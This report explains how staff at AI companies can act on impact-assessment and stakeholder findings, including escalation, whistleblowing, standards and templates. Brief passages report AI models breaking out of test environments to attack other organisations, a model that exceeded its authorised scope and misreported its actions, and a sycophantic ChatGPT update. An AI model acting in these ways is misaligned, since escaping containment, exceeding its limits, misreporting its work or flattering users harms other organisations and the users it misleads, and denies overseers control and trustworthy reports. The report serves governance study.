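# How employees of AI companies can act on what stakeholder engagement and impact assessments find, and how whistleblowers are protected

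## What engagement and impact assessments produce, and who inside the company learns of it

AI companies learn what their systems do to people mainly through stakeholder engagement and impact assessments. Stakeholder engagement means consulting people who use an AI system, are affected by it or have relevant knowledge, in order to shape decisions about it. An impact assessment is an organisation's structured study of what a system may do to people, groups or society, carried out before or during the system's use. Both can produce a finding, which is a specific statement, with evidence, that the system causes or may cause harm. For example, a finding might state that a chatbot gave crash-diet plans to 40 of 100 test accounts with a stated age of 13. This is specific enough for a colleague to repeat the test and an engineer to try to fix the fault, unlike the opinion that the chatbot is bad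 for teenagers.

The staff who produce findings often hear of a harm before anyone else in the company, but most of them cannot change the product. Their responses range from filing a bug report to quitting. Some become whistleblowers, meaning workers or other insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A whistleblower need not leak a document or call a journalist, though legal definitions are narrower and differ from country to country.

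### Engagement

*Stakeholder interactions*, guidance for businesses from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, lists as stakeholders not only customers, staff and shareholders but also people whose personal information went into the training data, workers who annotate data, and anyone an AI system monitors. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) lists interviews, meetings, project reviews, participatory design workshops and crowdsourcing as the usual ways to engage them.

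Interviews and user research tend to reveal failures that affect one group of users but that developers never encounter themselves. MBIE's example is speech recognition that does not understand some accents, so people who speak with them may give up on the service. Sometimes a new feature prompts the research. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace OpenAI's first study of its chatbot's effect on emotional well-being to the humanlike voice mode of May 2024. During a live-streamed demonstration, the voice became so flirtatious that the company cut the sound.

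A community panel can find a problem that the product team wasn't looking for. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes a standing panel of outside experts in education, law, social justice and economic development, which a large technology firm has convened since 2019. (The paper does not name the firm, but the staff who organise the panel write from Google Research.) Product teams show the panel their system, real examples of how it works and the failures they already know of. Some teams wanted approval for methods of estimating users' demographics, so that they could measure whether a product worked equally well for every group. Discussion with the panel revealed that people had reason, given the history of misuse, not to trust big technology companies to collect or keep such data safely, a problem that a better estimation method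 would not solve.

Anthropic has asked members of the public to propose and debate rules for a model's behaviour. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Deep Ganguli, of Anthropic's societal impacts team, described this work at a workshop in June 2024. The participants used Polis, an online tool for gathering and analysing the opinions of large groups, and the developers trained a model on rules that drew on the results. The model seemed less biased, though Ganguli acknowledged that outside validation would be valuable.

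Outside experts also test finished products, whether or not the company invites them. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Typical end-users were involved in 58% of cases and outside domain experts in 23%. While 32% of respondents said their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Most of the contact came through prototype or usability tests, after the team had fixed the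 system's purpose and main features. This was a convenience sample, with most respondents from a paid research platform, so the percentages are rough. A company that consults only its users will get findings about them, and will learn of harm to other people through complaints, the press, or an employee who happens to notice.

### Impact assessment

Algorithmic impact assessment is modelled on environmental assessment. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Reisman and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Canada made it mandatory for federal institutions in 2019. A Canadian agency that wants to automate decisions must evaluate the likely effects on rights, fairness and administrative accountability, as *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) explains. To take an invented example, an agency might find that its tool for screening benefit claims gives refused applicants no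 reasons they could challenge on appeal.

In a human rights assessment, staff start from the rights in international agreements, such as privacy, health and non-discrimination, and look for ways the system could infringe them. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, recommend judging severity by the three criteria in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights: scope (how many people are affected), scale (how grave the harm is) and remediability (whether the harm can be repaired).

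OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT write erotica, shows how the criteria work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's age detection misclassified roughly 12% of minors, and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If that rate held for all of them, the scope would be about 12 million children. Scale and remediability would depend on how the exposure affected them. One of OpenAI's wellbeing advisers feared suicides, so the worst case could not be remedied.

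Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies that deploy certain high-risk systems, and private firms that use them to score people for credit or insurance, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must set out who the system will affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs. The duty falls on the organisation that deploys the system, which is often the AI company's customer.

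Data protection assessments are narrower. They cover why an organisation holds personal data and what could go wrong for the people the data describes. India's rules require some of the more significant holders of personal data to commission an assessment every year. A typical finding would be that a chatbot's logs keep health details longer than any stated purpose requires.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some laws define them by the computing power they use. Their staff also assess risk by testing models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour that breaks instructions. Part of this testing is red teaming, a structured effort to find a system's flaws by attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company counts a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown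 flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra met that threshold. OpenAI released the model anyway in September 2026, with stronger protections that included stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does internally (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Later that month, the company decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that this was because the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. So findings can stop a launch,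 at least where the company measures each model against a set standard before release.

### Who does the work, and why they mostly advise

Several kinds of staff share this work. Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of them from Google, name teams for human rights, user experience research, content policy, responsible innovation, and trust and safety (the people who deal with abuse and harmful content). Frontier developers also have red teams and evaluation researchers. Companies expect some researchers and product staff to carry findings forward as well. *Going public* (2023) drew on interviews with nine practitioners from commercial labs, some of them in that position.

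Contractors also see a lot because they label data and moderate content, but speaking up is harder for them. Krystal Kauffman, who researches data work, told the National Academies workshop about content moderators in Kenya who work under heavy surveillance and in constant fear of being reprimanded or fired.

Nearly all of these people only advise. Smith-Loud and colleagues write that the roundtable has no veto over products and no formal place in the firm's AI governance, and that the internal team that runs it supplies "inputs" to decisions that others make. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) likewise gives the company's panel of outside specialists the job of advising and posing questions, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* adds that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make".

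There is a case for this arrangement. Someone has to weigh a possible harm against everything else a product does, and executives could blame a panel with the power to block launches for the ones it let through. The drawback is that the company can ignore unwelcome advice. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the council's eight members unanimously warned OpenAI against adult mode, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access. OpenAI kept working on it. The company later postponed the launch indefinitely but maintained that the feature was still coming.

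Advisers often do not choose what to examine. When Kallina and colleagues asked practitioners who decides the scope of consultation, 44% named the developer team, 35% named top executives, and 35% named the legal team. Only 14% named an ethics owner and 9% a user-experience researcher. Risk staff may also start work only after the big decisions have been made. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced adult mode on X without telling the company's staff.

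Company structure explains some of this. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) argues for keeping the team that checks a system separate from the product team, because product teams are closer to revenue and tend to dominate when a company merges the two. Product managers who have influence may also think the job belongs to someone else. Some of those interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), usually at larger companies, said they had not acted because they believed other teams were handling it.

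### What a worker can do with a finding

The options, in rough order of what they cost the worker:

1. Ordinary product work. The worker takes the finding to the decision owner, the named person with the authority to change, delay or approve the system, and the team deals with it. Advice on ChatGPT's parental controls went this way: OpenAI says that council members helped it choose which controls to build first and how to alert parents to a teenager in distress.
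2. Escalation, which means taking the finding to a higher level because the first decision owner has refused it or not answered. Concerns do not always fare better at the top. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, tells of two employees who emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on time. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.
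3. Formal dissent. Under a dissent procedure, an employee records disagreement with a decision and gets a reasoned reply from someone independent. The price is a written disagreement, usually with one's own managers.
4. An internal report. A reporting channel is a route for reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger; an internal one might lead to a compliance office or the board. The subject is now often a colleague's conduct as well as a product's faults, and relations at work can suffer accordingly.
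5. Joint action, such as a petition or an open letter from many employees. Numbers give each signatory some cover, but management can read the names.
6. A report to an authority, such as a regulator. If the law forbids punishing the person who made it, the report is a protected disclosure. Retaliation is the punishment itself: dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or anything else done to a worker for raising a concern.
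7. Publication, in the press or under the worker's own name. Contracts matter a great deal at this point. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal a company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even with public facts. The OpenAI workers who told the Times that no new security protocols had followed the emails had no authorisation to speak publicly, and the story does not name them.
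8. Resignation. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and set out his criticisms in an essay for The Atlantic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). A month earlier a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning. Others had left AI labs that way before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that this time key staff who were staying at the company publicly endorsed the view.

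The order will not hold for everyone. A senior researcher with three job offers may lose little by resigning, while a contractor on a work visa may risk a lot by making a single internal report. Resigning also hurts the cause, because the person who leaves loses access to later findings.

### Three kinds of finding

Which of these options makes sense depends heavily on what the finding is about.

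Some findings show a breach of law. If a bank in the EU starts using a high-risk system to score loan applicants without doing the Article 27 assessment, it has broken the AI Act, even if the system has hurt no one. An employee who discovers this can name the rule and the authority that enforces it, and whistleblower laws protect this kind of report most reliably.

Other findings concern serious dangers that break no law. Weak monitoring of a model under test, for example, may be reckless but legal. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, relays an Axios report of November 2026 that staff at both companies thought new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. That danger may also break no law. In such cases the worker has evidence and professional judgement but perhaps no rule to cite, and the company can answer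 that it has done nothing wrong.

The remaining kind is a harm that is lawful and diffuse. Erotica for adults is legal in many countries, and the emotional dependence OpenAI's council feared would appear as a small shift across a very large number of users, most of whom might be fine. The distrust the roundtable identified is similar. Because it is hard to name a victim or a date, an employee may have no specific incident to report to a regulator, and ordinary product work or joint action will often be more promising.

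One product can raise more than one kind of finding. Adult mode might foster dependence in adults, which is lawful, and also give minors access, which may breach child-protection rules in some places. Findings can also change over time. The two OpenAI employees' emails described a danger, but once the models had attacked other companies' systems, there was also a question of whether someone had broken the law.

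## Why findings often change nothing

Researchers have been interviewing and surveying people who do this work since about 2019, and the interviewees often describe findings that colleagues accepted and nobody acted on. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 such studies. ("Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and the other effects of AI on people.)

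Some of the early results are out of date. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs. When someone did test a model for bias, it was usually because one employee cared or because the press had already found a problem. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated roles, routine fairness tests and internal databases of failures that users have reported. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. But Deng and colleagues conclude that organisational support is still uneven and training is still limited. Companies seem to produce findings more systematically than they used to, but the interviews suggest that what they do with those findings has changed less.

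### The main studies

Five studies examine this in the most detail. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff found product teams generally agreeable, but had little authority themselves and relied on persuasion and personal contacts. Launch schedules, metrics and frequent reorganisations hindered their work, and those who pressed a concern risked their careers.

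For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Some of the companies had formal reviews before release by then, but the interviewees still had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over getting them fixed. They won changes mainly when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis.

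Widder, Zhen and colleagues (*It's about power*, 2023) surveyed 115 people who work on software about ethical concerns they had had with any system at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Software engineers are fairly well paid and can usually find another job, but those in the study often lacked the power to get a concern resolved.

In *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues had 16 people from three company teams and one activist group play a card game. Players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a user or an event, such as a blind user or locusts, and discuss what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the players about how this compared with their usual discussions. At work, the company staff limited what they said based on what counted as "in scope" and who was in the room.

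The fifth is the survey by Kallina and colleagues, whose follow-up interviews also covered why managers resist what consultation turns up.

None of this shows how often findings fail to change anything. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 80% of the algorithm auditors surveyed had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure is a share of auditors, so most of their recommendations may still have been implemented. The interview samples also lean towards people with complaints. *It's about power* recruited people who had ethical concerns, and warns that its results cannot show how common any concern is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most constrained staff may be missing. The samples also include few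 of the managers who rejected findings.

The evidence also has narrow coverage. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia, and the companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* were mainly enterprise and social media firms, which may differ from frontier developers. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Interviews can show how a finding fails to lead to change, but not whether it would have led to change without a particular obstacle.

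### Seven causes

The studies point to seven causes, and several may apply in the same case. Each tends to leave a sign that a worker or someone reviewing the company's system can look for.

| Cause | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Launch deadline | The team agrees with the finding and moves the fix to "after launch", with no date |
| No metric for the harm | The first reply asks for a number, or for the threshold the system has to meet |
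| No decision owner | Everyone in the meeting is supportive, and nobody there can approve the fix |
| Design already fixed | The first outsiders anyone consults are testing a working prototype |
| Reorganisation | The manager who promised the fix has moved, and the successor has never heard of it |
| Consultation aimed at sales and compliance | The list of people to consult has customers and lawyers on it, but not the other people the system affects |
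| Fear of seeming negative | Colleagues agree in private and say nothing when a manager is present |

Deadlines can keep findings from changing a product even when the product team welcomes them. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that product teams liked her suggestions but felt pressure to release on dates that executives had set with investors in mind. An applied scientist in *Minimum Viable Ethics* joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Tight deadlines also favour quick patches. One company added a list of blocked terms before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

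Metrics matter because companies set goals and judge staff by them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the platform should slow some activity down. To persuade anyone, he needed proof that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who tried fairness toolkits asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often no law or standard set the threshold. Findings from stakeholder engagement are at a particular disadvantage because they may consist of what a few people said about their lives. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) argues that the usual practices of AI ethics favour numbers so heavily that they push lived experience aside. Even a metric may not be enough. One team in Ahlawat and colleagues' study added a fairness measure to the software their company uses to compare versions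 of a product, then found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem.

Product managers usually have the authority to make a change, so it is easy to miss that no one has a duty to respond to the finding. A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, and had to search the company for products to work on. Many participants did not know how product teams made their final decisions. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, disrupts plans and competes with other work, and some product teams told ethics staff openly that they would not act on a criticism. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 published toolkits and found that, with few exceptions, they lacked guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation.

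Late findings often change nothing because the decisions they bear on are hard to reverse. Teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before deploying it. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had adapted by focusing on fixes that would still work at that point and spending less time recommending deeper ones, such as collecting new data. Nearly all the practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said their own management or a customer's had set the system's purpose, and none had worked it out with the people the system would affect. Yet several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a problem whose solution was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is very hard to recommend once the feature exists. There has been some improvement in timing. Deng and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which teams looked for biased data and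 unequal effects while they were still defining the problem.

Reorganisation is especially damaging because this work depends so much on personal relationships. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Companies can also cut whole teams. Several participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs before or after their interviews. Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in 2023 and, as *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* recounts, defended the decision by saying that individual staff had moved into product teams. That defence has some merit, since people who work closely with a product hear about plans earlier, but they may also end up reporting to the managers whose launches they are supposed to question.

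A company's reasons for consulting people limit which findings it can use. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended consultation as a way to share decision power with the people affected. Only 11% of the practitioners they surveyed gave that as a reason, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 41% wanted a better fit with customers' expectations. The 28% who cited legal requirements tended to rank them near the top. Teams that expected their system to affect non-users or the public were not significantly more likely to involve them. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management was concerned only about bad press. The same interviewee described pressure to get the answers management wanted.

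Staff can turn these priorities to their advantage. A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that one lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. But relying on legal requirements narrows the work. When another participant's team moved from transparency and explainability to compliance, it lost the wider view of what might harm users. A product manager said there is "virtually no way" to start work on a fairness problem when it carries no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product. Work on lawful, diffuse harms is therefore the most likely to stall, along with work on harms to groups too small to show up in a product's main figures.

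### Why people hold back

Some findings never reach a decision because the people who have them keep quiet. A woman in *Power and Play* had heard that she was too negative at work, and was trying to voice disagreement only about what she felt most strongly about. Another participant said it was hard to object in large company meetings where people responded to a new technology with a stream of enthusiastic emojis. Colleagues tended to treat concerns as out of scope, or as edge cases that would never happen, and rarely said they were wrong. When someone raised the climate impact of large language models, the response was that the team had instructions to use them.

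Formal assessment can have the same effect. One participant worried about dystopian uses of technology but said she probably would not mention them in an ethical impact assessment, because they would not seem applicable. Others found that the questions in the company's internal tools were narrow, such as whether a model used protected demographic data.

Many participants said it mattered whether a manager was present, as did age, gender and an engineering background. But one team that played the game with its manager said they spoke freely, perhaps because they had worked together on ethics before. In another team, which often discussed safety, a man told his colleagues for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. The researchers doubt that a game can change a product directly, but think it may help people find allies.

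Employees can have good reason to be cautious. One man whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left after realising that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with no protection. Women and people of colour often felt more exposed. Several participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who, by Widder's account, was fired by Google in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of ever larger language models.

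### What engineers did with their concerns

The concerns of the engineers in *It's about power* varied widely in size, which strongly affected what happened next. Bugs were the easiest to deal with. For example, one engineer reported an error in safety software for construction cranes soon after several widely publicised accidents, and the company investigated and traced the error to a data entry mistake.

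Deliberate features were harder to change. An engineer thought that rounding GPS coordinates would wrongly deny some people flood insurance, and proposed that the software flag borderline properties for further checks. The client said she didn't care. The engineer's manager reprimanded him for speaking up and threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer objected to an app that tracked employees' locations, and suggested turning tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but rejected the fix as too much work.

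Some employees had more success by appealing to the company's practical interests. A machine-learning researcher feared that a system to identify faces would be used for surveillance. He persuaded managers to build one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, arguing that the team was too short-staffed for the harder task. An engineer on hospital software instead refused directly, telling his manager that he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and management then reconsidered whether it needed the update.

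When engineers objected to the company's whole business, such as payday lending or weapons, they saw few options other than leaving. Leaving had unpredictable effects. Some companies hired a replacement, but one client cancelled a project after a contractor quit. Leaving was much easier for engineers with savings and no dependants than for those whose visa depended on the job. Several engineers described anxiety or depression after raising a concern, and one was sick in the car park before work.

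Regret appears to be widespread among developers. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers in Oslo analysed a 2024 survey of 421 developers and found that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The sample is larger than in any of the interview studies, but this regret does not show that any of the developers reported a specific finding and saw nothing change.

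### The employer's case

Employers have reasons for not acting on every finding. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that a small team could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. His point about capacity is fair, but his claim that ethical problems rarely surfaced there is less convincing, because academics had publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

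Some findings are weak because many of the risks that ethics staff raise are predictions about products nobody has used yet. When a company does make a change, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the change prevented anything. Several ethics professionals in *Minimum Viable Ethics* thought it reasonable to release some products as openly experimental and see how people used them, since no team can anticipate every problem. But any harm from the experiment then falls on the public. Two participants said the company had already known about problems that dominated the news after a release, but had not prioritised them.

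Findings can also conflict. Fairness tests usually require data about users' race or sex, but the distrust that the Equitable AI Research Roundtable identified is a reason not to collect it. Ethics staff bring their own priorities to such conflicts. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy. This means a product manager who overrules the ethics team may sometimes be closer to what users want.

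Findings may also change nothing because a fix would be expensive, delay something useful, or do harm of its own. For example, blocking every output that contains certain identity terms reduces the risk of abuse but can also remove the groups those terms describe from the outputs. Some ethics staff accepted that product managers should make the final decision, because managers also have to consider expense and the benefit to users. But product teams may overestimate the drawbacks. One interviewee often heard that fairness work would make models less accurate, but had not found this to be true in practice.

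These are good reasons to reject particular findings, but they do not justify leaving a finding unanswered, or deciding before anyone has the results that they will not matter, as in the applied scientist's case. An employer who thinks the evidence is thin or the fix too expensive can say so, so the worker knows whether to run more tests or propose something cheaper.

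## How to turn a finding into a decision

A procedure for handling findings should require someone with authority to respond to each one. In a typical procedure, staff state the finding, rate the severity of the harm, name the person who will decide what to do, and set a deadline. That person records the decision and the reasons for it. The team then tests any changes it made, and someone tells the people who were consulted what happened as a result.

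Staff can track all this in a findings register, which can be a spreadsheet listing each finding's owner, deadline, decision, reasons and later check. Companies already keep similar registers for technology risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, recommends using them to alert senior leaders to risks in single systems. A findings register could also alert them to a harm that would otherwise reach them only if an employee emailed the chief executive.

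The example below is invented. A company supplies city governments with a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits. Its researchers interview 24 claimants and write up 18 findings, one of which is that the chatbot often misleads people who write to it in a second language.

### What the standards cover

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes an organisation should aim for under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each. NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, to misinformation, and to climate change. The provisions on feedback and response do not depend on those topics, but their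 wording may still change.

Two international standards come from ISO and IEC, the main global standards bodies. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements that auditors can certify a company against. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting impact assessments.

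The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give the most direct guidance on what to do with findings. They apply to all companies but are not legally binding. Under Principle 19, a company should integrate the findings of its assessments across the relevant parts of the business and take appropriate action.

| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | UN Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
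| State the finding | Document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact (Map 5.1) | Document actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts (42005, 6.8) | Identify impacts, consulting the people affected (18) |
| Rate severity | Prioritise by impact, likelihood and available resources (Manage 1.2) | Set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses (42005, 5.7) | Deal first with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable (24) |
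| Name an owner | Document roles; executives take responsibility for risk decisions (Govern 2.1, 2.3) | Allocate responsibilities (42001, 5.3; 42005, 5.6) | Assign responsibility at the right level, with a budget (19) |
| Set a deadline | No time limit | No time limit for a finding; plans to meet AI objectives need a completion date (42001, 6.2) | No time limit |
| Record the decision | Document the response and any risk that remains (Manage 1.3, 1.4) | Management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk (42001, 6.1.3) | No set form |
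| Test the change | Document measurable improvements or declines (Measure 4.3) | Review whether corrective action worked (42001, 10.2) | Track effectiveness, using feedback from the people affected (20) |
| Report back | Tell affected communities about incidents and errors (Manage 4.3) | Decide how to report results inside and outside (42005, 5.10) | Publish enough for outsiders to judge the response (21) |

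None of these texts sets a deadline for answering a finding, and none of the listed provisions entitles the employee who raised it to a reply. They also leave the company free to reject the finding, so a company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still reject most of what its researchers find, provided it followed its own process and documented the results. Govern 5.2 in NIST's framework covers incorporating "adjudicated feedback" into a system's design, meaning feedback that someone has judged, but NIST does not specify who should judge it.

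### Stating the finding

A decision owner needs to know who is harmed, how, how often, how sure the researchers are, and what change they want. Raw interview notes rarely contain all of this. In the example, five of the nine interviewees who had learned English as adults said that the chatbot had misled them, and one now had her daughter type the questions. These interviews are good evidence of a problem, but they don't provide an error rate.

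The researchers can send the finding as it stands or measure it first. Here they choose to measure. They collect 500 questions from second-language speakers and 500 from other users, matched by topic, and benefits advisers mark the chatbot's answers without knowing who asked. The advisers mark 70 answers to the first group as wrong (14%) and 25 to the second (5%). With samples of this size, the true gap is probably between 5 and 13 percentage points. The finding now reads:

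> People who write in a second language get wrong answers to 14% of their questions, against 5% for other users. In 21 of the 70 wrong answers, the chatbot told an eligible person that they could not claim. We ask that the chatbot restate each eligibility question in plain words and have the user confirm the restatement before it answers. Until it can do this, it should pass unclear eligibility questions to a human adviser.

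Many findings never lead to a decision because they contain no request. "The chatbot should be more inclusive" leaves the product team to work out what to do, and a busy team probably won't. A request can also be too rigid, so it helps to include a second option that takes less work.

Waiting for a numerical estimate can be just as harmful when the damage is serious or nobody knows how to measure it. NIST lists feedback from outside the development team among the acceptable grounds for estimating an impact, and Measure 3.2 covers tracking risks for which no metric exists yet. A company can accept these findings if its form has a field for the level of confidence and the reasons for it, and if a finding without a percentage still counts.

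In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations and a small user trial looked good, so it went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block future releases, even when the metrics looked good. But the testers' warning was vague. It would have been harder to dismiss if they had written a note with three sample conversations, a guess at which users might be harmed and a request for one more week of testing.

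### Two templates

Companies often gather findings on an impact assessment form. Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* in June 2022. The team describes the system and each intended use, then lists the stakeholders with the possible benefits and harms for each. It then answers questions about known limitations, failure, misuse and data, and says whether the system counts as a "sensitive use", for example because it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities. Finally, the team lists the harms beside its first ideas for reducing them, and reviewers sign off.

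*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes a template developed at Nokia Bell Labs. The researchers drew up a first version with two compliance experts, then revised it in sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. The template has sections on the system's use, risks, mitigation, benefits and governance. It groups risks by whether they come from the technology, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects on society. An earlier idea was to group them by who would be harmed, but practitioners found it hard to imagine realistic risks that way.

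The Nokia template has space beside each risk to rate its likelihood and level as high, medium or low. This makes it easier to compare 18 findings and decide which to take first. It also comes with 32 short statements to prompt the people filling it in, whereas Microsoft provides a separate guide. Bogucka and colleagues see their template's equal emphasis on benefits as another difference from existing templates, though Microsoft's covers benefits too. Microsoft's advantage is that reviewers sign the completed assessment, but signing a list of harms doesn't necessarily mean they have decided anything about them. Neither template gives each harm its own decision owner, deadline or recorded decision, so a company using either still needs a register.

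To evaluate the Nokia template, eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared a completed report on an AI meeting assistant with a more generic one. They rated the template's report as more complete and broader in scope, though it scored lower for alignment with the EU's AI Act than with the NIST or ISO frameworks. One engineer said its risk section was enough to convince her that the assistant was high risk. The study did not test whether the report led anyone to change the assistant. It describes the eight practitioners as different people from those who helped design the template, yet lists them with the same ages, qualifications and roles as eight of the designers. If they were the same people, their ratings are weaker evidence of the template's quality.

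Bogucka and colleagues acknowledge that people may be afraid to report negative impacts, and that the resulting assessment would understate problems. An assessment form cannot fix this underreporting by itself.

### Rating severity

The UN's three criteria (scope, scale and remediability) are a good starting point for rating a finding. The example chatbot answers 20,000 questions a month, 3,000 of them from second-language speakers. At a 5% error rate, 150 of those 3,000 answers would be wrong. The actual rate is 14%, so 420 are wrong. About 126 of those wrongly tell an eligible person that they cannot claim, which could cost someone a month's rent. The city may be able to backdate a claim, but someone who believes they are ineligible may never come back, and backdating will not undo an eviction. The researchers rate the finding as high.

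Averaging these figures can hide a serious finding. The error rate across all users is about 6%, which might look acceptable on a product manager's dashboard, but second-language speakers face a much higher risk each time they ask. The other users still receive 850 wrong answers a month, about twice as many as second-language speakers do, so fixing only the gap would leave most of the wrong answers in place. The researchers should report both the difference in risk and the number of wrong answers each group receives.

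The NIST and UN approaches can produce different priorities. Under NIST's framework, severity and likelihood inform a judgement about risk tolerance, the amount and type of risk that the organisation's leaders are willing to accept. The UN criteria start from the harm to people, whatever the company would tolerate. Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that NIST's framework does not refer to the UN principles. NIST's approach has a practical advantage, since no company can investigate every conceivable disaster and considering likelihood helps to rule some out. But leaders may set the tolerance with the company's own losses in mind, so that harm to people with little money or influence looks minor.

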